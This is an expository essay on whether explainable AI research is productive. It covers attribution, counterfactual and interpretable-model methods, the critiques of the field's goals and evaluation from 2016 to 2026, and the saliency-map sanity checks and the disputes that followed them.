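# Is explainable AI research unproductive? The critiques of its goals and methods, and the replies

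## What explainable AI set out to do, and what critics mean by unproductive

Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on methods that help people understand how a machine-learning model behaves and why it produces its outputs. Many early AI programs used rules written by hand and could print the chain of rules behind each answer. A neural network contains no such chain, so people need other ways to explain its outputs. Its developers choose a design and a set of examples, and a training procedure adjusts the network's weights, which can be millions of numbers or far more, until the outputs fit the examples. Anyone with access can read every weight, but this does not show why a particular input led to a particular output. Researchers call a trained network a black box because people can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow what happens in between.

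Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that a model can be a black box to one person and not to another, since its developer may understand parts of it that a doctor or a member of the public cannot. Researchers also differ in how they use the field's terms. Some keep "interpretability" for models that people can read directly and "explainability" for explanations that come from outside the model. Others use the two words interchangeably, so critics of "interpretability research" and critics of "XAI" are often talking about the same papers.

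### A refused loan

Credit is a convenient example because US lenders must give refused applicants the reasons. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require this. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes the opacity of current models as a legal barrier to using them for mortgages. Suppose a bank's neural network turns down an application, and the applicant asks why.

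A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to a single output. Suppose the network gives the average applicant a 70% chance of repaying and this applicant 40%. An attribution might divide the 30-point gap into minus 20 for a low income, minus 15 for a missed payment and plus 5 for a long spell in the same job. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the network and fits a weighted sum to the results; the weights are the explanation. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. In principle, it adds the inputs to the calculation in every possible order and averages the change each one makes when added, but with many inputs the software has to estimate this average. For an image, the attributions form a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency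 map.

Attributions of this kind are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method produces them after training and the network remains as opaque as before. They can therefore vary in faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. LIME's weighted sum is much simpler than the network and may match it badly.

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output, rather than how much each variable contributed. In the example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), the applicant earns £30,000 and would have been offered a loan with an income of £45,000. The general form is that the model returned score p because variables V had the values v₁, v₂ and so on, and would have returned p′ if V had taken the values v₁′, v₂′ and so on, with all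 other variables constant. The ideal counterfactual alters the values as little as possible, so somebody has to choose a measure of distance between one applicant and another. Wachter and colleagues accept that the nearest change is not always the most useful, since an applicant cannot alter some variables, and they suggest offering several counterfactuals. They like the method because it gives the applicant something to act on or contest, and spares the bank the very hard job of conveying the network's internal state to a layperson. However, nobody can tell from the £45,000 figure how the network treats income in other cases.

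The bank could also replace the network with an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its decision rule directly. FICO, the US credit-scoring company, ran a competition on real applications for home-equity credit lines, and *TED* (2018) prints two rules learned from that data. An applicant with at least 23 satisfactory credit accounts is a good risk if an external risk score is 70 or more and the applicant is using no more than 63% of the available revolving credit. With 22 accounts or fewer, the score has to be at least 76, but credit use can go up to 78%. Someone with 25 accounts, a score of 65 and 40% credit use fails only the score condition, so the bank can explain that the score was too low. That explanation is faithful because it comes directly from the rule used to make the decision.

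The usual worry about such models is that they are less accurate. On the FICO data the difference was small. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021), in *AI Explainability 360*, report 72% accuracy for a model of two rules with three conditions each, against about 74% for the best model of any kind. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), an interpretable model that adds up points was 73.8% accurate and a neural network 73.1%, with a spread of about two percentage points on each figure. But these results come from tables of credit records. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in a *Position* paper, prefer interpretable models wherever they are feasible but concede that nobody has a readable substitute for large language models and many other modern systems.

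Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what a network computes from its weights and its activations, the numbers it produces on the way from input to output. They may train a probe, a small classifier that detects one chosen property in the activations, such as a loan applicant's race. Or they may train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active features that people can label. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) mapped which groups of neurons in a language model responded most to race when the model was given questions about loan approvals and interest rates. It found that the signal peaked sharply at the name of the applicant's university when that was Brigham Young or Howard.

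This would be of little use to the applicant. It might be much more useful to a regulator looking for hidden discrimination, if the signal affects decisions, but checking that also requires evidence about outputs. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes one such audit, which restricted the model's responses to approval or denial and compared its decisions for Black and White applicants within the same band of credit scores.

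Moshkovitz and colleagues count two more families of methods as XAI. The first traces an output back to particular training examples. The second treats the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes out as an explanation of its answer.

### What DARPA asked for

Work on explaining AI programs goes back to the 1970s. It became an organised field with a name in 2016, when the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) called for proposals. The call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), sought techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming generation of AI systems. The intended end users were people who depend on a system's output but did not build it, such as an intelligence analyst whose software flags activity for investigation. The four-year programme was due to start in May 2017.

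The word "appropriately" is important in that aim, because a loan officer who reads an explanation and then accepts every recommendation, including the wrong ones, trusts the model more but uses it worse. Researchers call this overreliance. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing by the programme manager David Gunning (2017), lists the questions a user should be able to put to a system. The first are why the system did one thing and why it did not do another, and an attribution or a counterfactual is at least relevant to those. The list also includes "When can I trust you?", which is harder to answer because it depends on how the model performs over many cases, not on any single loan.

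DARPA suggested three routes to explainable AI: altering deep networks so that they learn more explainable features, training interpretable models, and treating any model as a black box and inferring a simpler approximation of it. LIME was its example of the last route. According to Afroogh and colleagues, the programme made post-hoc methods mainstream, and interpretable designs became something of an afterthought.

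The call also set out how to judge the results. Users would carry out tasks with the explainable system, and an evaluator would measure both the model's accuracy and how far the explanations helped users understand and manage it. The evaluator would then run existing machine-learning techniques with a basic interface, as a baseline for the new system to beat. DARPA admitted that measuring the effectiveness of an explanation was itself a research problem. Still, as the field's main funder, it had asked for user experiments and baselines at the start, before critics demanded them.

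### The charge of unproductivity

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper wrote that most interpretability research "is not very productive" and that there was a growing consensus to that effect. The remark appeared in the *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of blog posts that Casper discussed that year on the podcast AXRP (2023). Moshkovitz and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2026 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's leading venues, saying that people generate explanations and then discard them without acting on them. Afroogh and colleagues cite critics who go further and describe XAI as "in trouble" or already "dead".

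At full strength the charge bundles together five claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. The field has no agreed goal. The evidence here is in the papers themselves: what they offer their methods for, and whether they define success precisely enough for anyone to check it. Bordt, Raidl and Von Luxburg (2025), in a *Position* paper, hold that the purpose of explanation algorithms often remains unclear. Variety alone does not prove the point. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) a loan officer wants to see similar past applicants, while a refused applicant wants to know what to change, and a field can serve both if each method's designers say which of them it is for.

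2. The methods fail tests. This takes experiments on models whose workings researchers already know or have deliberately altered. If someone scrambles the bank's network and the attribution for the refused loan hardly moves, the attribution was not tracking what the network had learned. Such a result counts against the method in the experiment, and against others only as far as they share its flaw.

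3. Explanations do not help people decide. Only experiments with people can settle this, with some participants seeing explanations and some not, and a count of how often each group gets the decision right. Pičulin et al. (2025), in another *Position* paper, argue that the field relies too much on tests without people, and so does not understand what its methods are worth.

4. There are limits in principle. A long run of failures cannot establish that; it takes a proof, and a proof reaches only as far as its assumptions. *Explainable AI works, but only when we don't need it* (2023) reports a talk by the theorist Ulrike von Luxburg, whose strong gut feeling was that nobody would be able to guarantee explainability. A feeling like that is a reason to look for a theorem.

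5. The tools have no competitive engineering use. The evidence needed is a comparison with a baseline on the same job, together with some record of what engineers actually use. A tool can work and still lose. If the bank can expose discrimination faster by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the university, it has no practical reason to study the network's internals.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. An attribution could match the network perfectly and still not help the loan officer spot a bad refusal, and an engineer could find a real bug with a method that nobody has properly defined. A defender who points to that bug has therefore not addressed a failed user experiment, and a saliency map's failure in one test does not prove that no explanation can ever work.

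### Three standards of productivity

Even with the claims separated, people disagree about what would count as success. Under the strictest standard, which is a practical one, research is productive if it leads to better decisions or better models. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* treats explanations as a means to these ends. The refused applicant uses an explanation to decide whether to put effort into changing some part of the application, and a developer uses one to improve a model. Casper's complaint rests on this standard, as did DARPA's plan for evaluation.

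A second standard is reliable knowledge about models, meaning claims that hold up when checked. Suraj Srinivas, who co-wrote the 2026 ICML paper, asks in a blog post whether the field has made any quantifiable claims about models that have lasted, and answers "I'm not sure" (Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*). Nanda distinguishes reliability from usefulness in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his mechanistic interpretability team's change of direction. He says that testing on an objective task helps researchers avoid fooling themselves, but that an insight can be true and still be of no use.

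The third standard is scientific understanding for its own sake. Its defenders want general theories of how networks learn and represent things, whether or not those theories have an immediate practical use. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, compares AI without theories to epidemiology without genetics. Potts also concedes that he cannot point to an interpretability success story in AI safety, so the defence does not depend on one. Some critics leave room for this kind of work. Casper accepts that exploratory research is necessary, and Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticise methods that promise to be useful, exempting research on model internals that is mainly meant to understand deep learning.

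It seems fairest to judge a piece of work by what its authors offered. The verdict on the finding about university names depends on which standard is used. If other researchers find the same signal in the same model, the finding is reliable knowledge about that model. It becomes more general science if it helps explain how language models store associations between people and groups. By the practical standard, it has achieved nothing yet. It would need to lead a lender to change its model, or help a regulator catch discrimination that ordinary testing had missed.

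## From 2016: the complaint that the field has no agreed goal

Readers can judge a paper by what its authors offered only if the authors make that clear. In the year of DARPA's call, Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that they usually did not, and that they called their models interpretable without defining the word. Lipton found no unwritten agreement on a definition in the literature either, and concluded that the word had no settled meaning and that claims using it had a "quasi-scientific character".

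### Several motives under one word

Researchers usually score a model by running it on examples it has not seen and comparing its outputs with the right answers. This doesn't require an explanation of the model, so Lipton reasoned that people who ask for one must want something the score doesn't measure, and he found that different people wanted quite different things.

Many authors wanted explanations in order to trust a model. If trust means confidence that the model performs well, a good score is enough. If it means willingness to hand over control, the kind of mistake also matters, because a model that fails on cases people find easy needs a supervisor however high its score. Other authors hoped to learn about causes in the world, although these models learn only associations. Some wanted to give human decision-makers useful information, and some wanted to check for discrimination. A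 list of similar past cases could help a doctor without revealing anything about how the model works, but it would do little for someone auditing a credit model for racial bias.

Another worry was that a model would fail once conditions changed. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. The rating matched the hospital records, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have denied asthma patients the treatment that had lowered their risk.

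The techniques varied as much as the motives. Some aim at transparency, which has several meanings. A model is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. Its training is transparent if researchers can prove things about it, for instance that it always reaches the same solution. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Its training is well understood, but nobody can simulate one with thousands of inputs, and a compact neural network might be easier to follow. A linear model's weights can also mislead. For example, the weight on flu vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has data on old age and immune problems.

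Post-hoc explanations do not aim at transparency, and Lipton warned that they can be plausible but misleading. People already give such explanations. Journalists and social scientists had shown that colleges often cited virtues such as "leadership" to explain admissions decisions that hid racial or gender discrimination.

Lipton therefore asked anyone claiming interpretability to specify a definition, and anyone offering a post-hoc method to state its objective and show evidence of meeting it. Without these, more experiments would not help, because nobody could say what they should test. Lipton argued from examples, so the essay shows that the motives conflict but not how many papers were at fault.

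### Who should judge an explanation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) based a proposal about evidence on this complaint. Researchers were relying on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and Google Scholar listed more than 20,000 publications in the field over five years.

Doshi-Velez and Kim began by asking when anyone needs an explanation. Software that sorts letters by postcode does not need one, since people have tested it thoroughly and its mistakes do little harm. Explanations are needed when the people who set a model's task could not write down everything they cared about. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty, which statisticians can quantify. A lender may want a fair model without being able to define fairness fully, and an engineer cannot list every situation in which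 a self-driving car might fail. An explanation is one way to make the effects of such gaps visible.

They then described three levels of evaluation:

- **Application-grounded.** Real users do the real job. Loan officers might decide on applications with the explanations in front of them, and the researcher would check whether they caught more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also wanted a comparison with explanations written by people.
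- **Human-grounded.** Ordinary people do a simplified task. They might see an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is right.
- **Functionally-grounded.** Nobody takes part. The researcher picks a measurable stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of conditions in a rule, and shows that a new method scores better on it.

Functionally-grounded tests are the cheapest, but they make most sense after experiments with people have shown that the stand-in measure corresponds to something useful. The general rule was that the evaluation should match the claim. A researcher who claims that a method helps doctors should test it with doctors, but counting the conditions in each rule is enough to support a claim that the method produces shorter rules.

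Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in each cell. Researchers could then look for patterns in which methods suit which tasks. Every cell would need its own experiment, which they admitted would be expensive. Nine years later, Moshkovitz and colleagues still list as an open problem what the field's equivalent of ImageNet would be. ImageNet is the shared image collection on which computer-vision researchers measured their progress.

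In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Miller (2017) argued that most work in the field used only "the researchers' intuition of what constitutes a 'good' explanation". He urged the field to build on what philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists had learned about how people select, present and evaluate explanations. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) compared the field to an asylum run by its inmates, because researchers were building explanations for themselves instead of for users.

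According to the research Miller reviews, people bring cognitive biases and social expectations to explanations. The risk in this remedy is that a designer who learns what people find satisfying could make explanations more convincing without making them more faithful.

### Krishnan's case against interpretability

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan questioned whether there was a black-box problem to solve.

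1. "Interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms. Nobody can therefore check whether a technical property, such as a short list of rules, captures what they mean.
2. In many cases, people who complain of a black box want interpretability for the sake of something else, for example to justify a decision or to prevent discrimination.
3. They can pursue those ends without anything that looks like an interpretation of the algorithm.
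4. So a lack of interpretability is not a problem in its own right. People who treat it as one have mistaken a possible solution for the problem, and they overlook other solutions.

Krishnan adds that even a perfect account of what happens inside a network might not provide the justification people want. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Pedeferri (2021) quotes a comparison to asking people why they gave an answer and being told how their neurons fired.

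The argument works well for discrimination, since a regulator can compare a bank's decisions on matched applications without looking inside its network. But the regulator can run only the comparisons somebody has thought of, and what Doshi-Velez and Kim call incompleteness includes biases nobody considered in advance. The pneumonia model would have passed an ordinary accuracy test, because the test records would have come from patients treated the same way. A doctor who could see from the model that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have had reason to object. Krishnan could answer that a careful trial would also expose the fault. It probably would, but it would put patients at risk, so interpretation may sometimes be safer.

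Appeals are a harder case for Krishnan. Zerilli argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that explanation matters when a person affected by an automated decision needs to know how the system reached it, for instance to challenge it. An applicant refused by a bank cannot dispute a wrongly recorded missed payment without learning that the payment counted. Group statistics showing that the bank is fair on average do not provide this information. However, the applicant needs to know only which facts counted, not how the whole network works.

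For some people, understanding may itself be the goal. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, write that people subject to algorithmic decisions in areas such as criminal justice arguably have a moral right to understand how those decisions came about. If they do, a better accuracy test would not satisfy that right. Scientists who study a model to learn something are in a similar position, since they want the explanation itself. Krishnan's second step, which covers "many cases", does not apply to either group.

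*Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* also replies to the first step, proposing to define all the disputed words through understanding, so that a system is interpretable if the relevant people, above all those affected by its decisions, can understand it. This settles whose understanding counts, but Pedeferri reports that Krishnan had already objected to definitions of this sort because they leave "understandable" unexplained. The proposal would need a test of understanding, and one candidate is Doshi-Velez and Kim's task of predicting the model's output.

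In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman examines four papers that argue explanation is unnecessary and concludes only that there is still room to think responsible AI requires it. Krishnan does not claim a decisive case for abandoning the concept either. The argument's most useful result is that a researcher who offers explanations as a way to prevent discrimination should have to show that the explanations add something to a direct test for discrimination.

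### Explanations without a purpose

The complaint persisted. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) describe a kind of paper they kept seeing at conferences. In it, the researchers call machine-learning models black boxes, give trust or bug-finding as the reason to explain them, and present some mathematics. They then show images that look just as a reader would expect, and their method wins on a benchmark they designed themselves. They never say who could use the explanations or for what.

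Freiesleben and König ask that every method serve at least one purpose, and that its creators show or at least clearly motivate how. They anticipate the objection that scientists may seek knowledge for its own sake, and reply that without an accepted definition of explanation, only a purpose connects a method to the real world. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) have since tried to supply a definition for one branch of the field. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that concern the model itself, refer to things that really exist in it, trace causes through its mechanism and make claims that an experiment could refute. If other researchers adopt this definition, the branch will have a much more definite goal than "interpretability".

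Even a method with a precise formula can lack a definite purpose. Suppose a refused applicant learns from a counterfactual explanation that the bank would have approved them had they been ten years younger. The applicant can't change their age to get approved, but could use the explanation to contest the decision as age discrimination. Freiesleben and König conclude that designers should leave age out of counterfactuals meant as advice but may include it in those meant for contesting a decision.

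Freiesleben and König also object to the benchmarks. A benchmark for image classifiers has a correct label for each picture, but nobody has a list of correct explanations. Researchers could judge an explanation by how well it serves its purpose. Instead, some choose a formal property, design a method to have it, and then mark down rival methods designed for something else. Freiesleben and König call such benchmarks advertising space. They chose not to single out any papers, so readers have only the word of two insiders and can't tell from the essay how much of the field fits the description.

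### A count of 617 papers

In their ICML 2026 paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues tried to supply the missing count. They searched the abstracts of 2023 and 2024 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three main machine-learning conferences, for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then picked out the 617 papers that were mainly about explaining models and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each.

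It found that 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution. Only 11% formally defined what they meant by explainability, although about 20% were presented as mainly theoretical. On closer inspection, the theory usually concerned side issues. Tests of faithfulness were reported in 56% of the papers, but only 11% included a study with human users.

The language model recorded what authors claimed without assessing whether the claims were true. By the same method, 76% of the papers showed or discussed a concrete practical effect of their explanations, but nobody verified this result. The results table also includes ICLR 2025, which is outside the stated period.

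To check the language model, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 22 of them (88%). The full survey involved more than 12,000 answers. Because the check was so small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. A 12% error rate would hardly change the finding that most papers propose methods, but it is as large as the 11% figures for definitions and user studies, so the exact values of those two are uncertain. A language model can easily spot a user study, however.

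The sample also doesn't fully fit the argument. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize post-hoc methods, but only about a quarter of the papers claimed to be mainly about post-hoc explanation of black-box models, and half claimed to be mainly about models that are interpretable by design. The survey was also about mathematical definitions, although Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that a problem statement need not be purely mathematical as long as it specifies what the authors are explaining and to whom. A paper could meet that standard in plain words and still count among the 89% with no formal definition.

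A smaller check of two related conferences in 2025 found similar results. At CVPR, which covers computer vision, none of the papers gave a formal definition, and at ACL, which covers language, about 4% did. User studies were more common at both conferences, at 19% and 20%. The figures show that researchers at the main machine-learning conferences concentrate on new methods and seldom run user studies, but the survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where researchers test explanations on people more often.

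### Methods before objectives

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field should have settled what its methods are meant to achieve, and how to tell whether they achieve it, before building them. One symptom is that people must choose settings that affect the explanation, though nobody has specified which aspect of it the settings are supposed to control. LIME's user, for example, must decide how far the altered copies of a loan application may differ from the original, and a sparse autoencoder's designer must decide how few features may be active at once.

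Another symptom is that a correct explanation can leave out what its user needs. A saliency map may highlight a breast lesion the radiologist has already found, without helping to determine whether it is dangerous or what to do next. In the same team's survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

They do not want researchers to stop developing methods. They ask authors, and the reviewers who decide what conferences publish, to apply five criteria.

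| Criterion | What passes | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A precise objective tied to a use and a user | A circular or missing goal |
| Falsifiable claims | A claim that some experiment could refute | A claim that authors treat as obvious |
| Faithfulness | A test that matches the stated objective | A picture offered as proof |
| Application | A concrete real-world use | "Helps trust" |
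| Evaluation in context | A test with the intended users in the intended setting | Synthetic scores alone |

Much of this repeats Lipton's paper and Doshi-Velez and Kim's. Moshkovitz and colleagues know that, and say earlier appeals failed even though researchers knew about the problem. They add a demand that reviewers give credit for defining a problem or designing an evaluation, which might change what researchers choose to work on.

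Their example of a good definition is the counterfactual explanation, because finding the smallest feasible change that would alter the decision is an exact aim. But what counts as feasible depends on what the applicant wants to do with the answer, as Freiesleben and König's example of age shows. A paper therefore needs to state the intended use as well as the formula, and the first criterion requires both.

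### Must the goal come first?

An obvious reply is that methods often precede theory. Engineers built deep neural networks that worked well before anyone could say why, and theorists still have only part of the explanation. Researchers might likewise come to agree on the goal of explanation methods by building and using them.

Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning always had a clear measure of progress. Even without a theory, researchers could check whether a new image classifier labelled more pictures correctly than the old one, and drop what failed. The group sees no such measure in XAI and expects more methods to add to the confusion. This is a good answer where the stated aim is as vague as "understanding" or "trust", but a weaker one where a tool has a job that can be scored, such as finding errors in a model.

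Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, want more work on jobs of that sort. They agree that the field is in crisis and open with Lipton's 2023 remark that it was still hard to connect a random interpretability paper's method to its stated motive. But they blame the confusion on two groups with incompatible aims. One, which they call BLUE XAI, makes explanations for the people who use a model or are affected by its decisions, and cares about trust, legal rights and ethics. These explanations have to be simple. The other, RED XAI, makes explanations for developers who want to find faults in a model or learn from it, and who can handle complicated output. The colours come from computer security, where a red team attacks a system and a blue team defends it.

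On this view, researchers often apply the standards of one group to the work of the other. Reviewers ask for studies with ordinary users even when only developers will see the explanations, which makes specialised debugging tools hard to publish. Freiesleben and König also reject the idea that every XAI paper needs a human study. If an explanation method is meant to estimate a quantity, for instance, researchers can measure its speed and accuracy.

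That is a fair objection to treating the 11% figure for user studies as a failure rate, but a method still needs a goal. Biecek and Samek call a method good if it provides a measurable benefit, which differs for a layperson, a radiologist and a developer. So they disagree with Moshkovitz and colleagues less about standards than about what to do next, since they think developers urgently need more methods. They suggest that the red side looks small partly because companies keep useful debugging tools secret. That may be true, but outsiders cannot use undisclosed successes as evidence.

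### A causal model as the missing answer key

In *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, Karimi (2026) disputes many critics' premise that explanations have no ground truth. Karimi thinks the ground truth is the true causal model of whatever the explanation is about.

A structural causal model lists the variables in a system and gives an equation that computes each variable from its direct causes and from outside influences that the model leaves unexplained. In symbols, V = f(pa(V), U), where pa(V) are the direct causes, or "parents", of V, and U is the outside influences, to which the model assigns probabilities. A researcher can use such a model to work out what would happen after an intervention, and what would have happened in a past case if something had been different.

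The difference matters to the refused applicant whom the bank told that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. That counterfactual held every other variable constant. But if the applicant changes jobs to earn more, they lose their long tenure with one employer, which the network may have counted in their favour. A causal model that included this link would account for the side effect.

Karimi sorts the field's questions into six, two each about the data, the model and the individual decision, and proves that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six accurately and completely. A second theorem shows that it is also necessary, because any model that differs from it gets at least one question wrong.

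Both results depend heavily on their premises. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches what the true causal model predicts, so the true model unsurprisingly supplies such answers. The proof of necessity assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions, and the conclusion follows almost immediately. Karimi replies that the theorems set an ideal to aim at, much as statisticians use the best possible classifier as a benchmark even though they can rarely build it.

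The ideal is hard to approach because researchers often cannot recover the true causal structure from data. Hidden common causes mislead them, and several structures can fit the same observations. Karimi admits that he is exchanging one hard problem for another, but he prefers a hard problem with a definite answer to more methods that nobody can evaluate. He also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Afroogh and colleagues, a group of more than 40 researchers. They still find no agreement on whom XAI is for, what it should achieve or how to measure success, and they would move much of the effort from explaining outputs to verifying them.

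The causal approach suits neural networks well because their weights already supply every equation. But researchers must still group the small steps into larger variables that people understand. Karimi accepts that no single grouping is correct for everyone and that the right level of detail depends on the user. Even with a complete causal model, researchers would need to decide whom an explanation is for and what that person needs to know.

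## From 2018: tests that popular explanation methods failed

Researchers can test an explanation method without first agreeing on what explanations are for. Whoever reads it, an explanation of a refused loan should at least depend on the network behind the decision. In 2018 researchers from Google Brain and Berkeley checked whether popular saliency methods met this requirement and found that some did not. Others later compared the methods with one another and ran them on artificial data where they already knew which features mattered.

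### How the methods compute their scores

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. One example was a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism". To explain why the classifier labelled a message "atheism", LIME makes altered copies of the message by deleting words at random. It then fits a weighted sum of the words in each copy to the probability of "atheism" that the classifier gives that copy. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit, with a copy at distance D counting in proportion to exp(−D²/σ²), where σ is a width that somebody has to choose. The sum may include only a limited number of words, and each word's weight is its score.

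For an image, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

The classifier was right about 94% of the messages held back for testing, but LIME gave high scores to "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. Ribeiro and colleagues also admitted that greying out patches cannot explain why a model labels a sepia photograph "retro", because the colour is not in any one patch, and that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, no weighted sum will match it.

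SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Let v(S) be the output to expect from the model with only the features in the set S to go on. If there are n features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The last bracket is the change in the expected output when feature i joins the set. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The score is therefore the average over all orderings that defines a Shapley value.

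Suppose a bank's network has two inputs and gives the average applicant a 70% chance of repaying. For one applicant, the expected output is 55% if we know only that their income is low, and 60% if we know only that they missed a payment. With both facts, the output is 40%. Low income lowers the output by 15 points if it is considered first and 20 if it is considered second, so its score is the average, −17.5. The missed payment lowers it by 10 or 15 points, so its score is −12.5. The two scores add up to −30, the full gap between 70% and 40%.

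Lundberg and Lee showed that only this formula has three properties at once: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three.

However, the proof takes v as given, and most models cannot run with missing inputs. A common solution is to fill the gaps with values from other applicants, as if the features were independent. This can produce impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old who has spent 25 years in the same job. The alternative is to use only values that fit the applicant's known features. The two approaches give the same v only when the features are independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the choice of v as often the most consequential one in the method.

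Gradient saliency maps need access to the inside of the network. For an input x and a class score f(x), the score of pixel i is the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is how fast the class score would change if that pixel changed slightly. The software gets all these derivatives in a single backward pass through the network. The resulting maps are speckled and hard to read, so researchers developed variants:

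- **Gradient × input** multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value.
- **Integrated gradients** starts from a baseline image x̄, often plain black, and averages the derivatives along the straight line from there to x. It then multiplies by the difference between the two images: (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα.
- **SmoothGrad** averages the maps for many noisy copies of the image.
- **Guided Backpropagation** throws away negative derivatives on the way back through the layers.
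- **GradCAM** uses derivatives at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map of regions. **Guided GradCAM** multiplies that map by the one from Guided Backpropagation.

Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, recounts that researchers at this stage judged the variants mainly by how the maps looked.

### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that do not rely on how the maps look. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, in stages from the output layer back to the input, and drew a new saliency map after each stage. In the other, they trained a network on images whose labels had been shuffled. Such a network can memorise its training set (theirs got more than 95% of it right), but it does no better than guessing on new images. In both tests,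 a map that depends on what the network has learned should change a lot.

The plain gradient and GradCAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. When the researchers randomized the weights of Inception v3, a large image classifier, in 17 steps, the maps from these last two methods showed no change, even once every weight was random.

Integrated gradients and gradient × input still produced maps with a visible outline of a bird after several rounds of scrambling, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their scores stayed similar. But the signs of the scores became random almost immediately, so pixels that had counted for "bird" now counted against it about half the time. Someone glancing at the heat map would probably miss this change.

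Adebayo and colleagues traced the surviving outlines to two causes. First, a method that multiplies by the input reproduces the picture in the map, whatever the derivatives are. Second, a convolutional layer compares neighbouring pixels, so its derivatives differ at edges even when its weights are random. The researchers ran an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in an image and contains no trained model. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. A developer who sees an outlined bird may therefore conclude that the network recognised the bird, even though an untrained network would have produced the same map.

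Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods that fail their tests cannot help with tasks such as finding bugs in a model. They called the paper a stepping stone towards stricter evaluation, not a verdict on existing methods.

### The dispute over the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, suspected that the choice of images had caused some of the failures. One of the 2018 datasets, MNIST, consists of handwritten digits on an empty background. The digit is the only thing to highlight, so the correct map for a trained network may look much like the map for one with random weights.

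They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object that belonged to a particular group. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both objects with a random network but only the espresso with the trained one. The plain gradient also highlighted only the espresso with the trained network. Yona and Greenfeld no longer saw a reason to prefer one method to the other, but they also worried that a test both methods pass is too weak to be very useful.

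*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) criticised the scoring. The test rewards a method whose maps look different after scrambling, and the paper proved that pure noise scores close to the best possible on the similarity measure used. Gradient maps are noisy, which may partly explain why they did so well.

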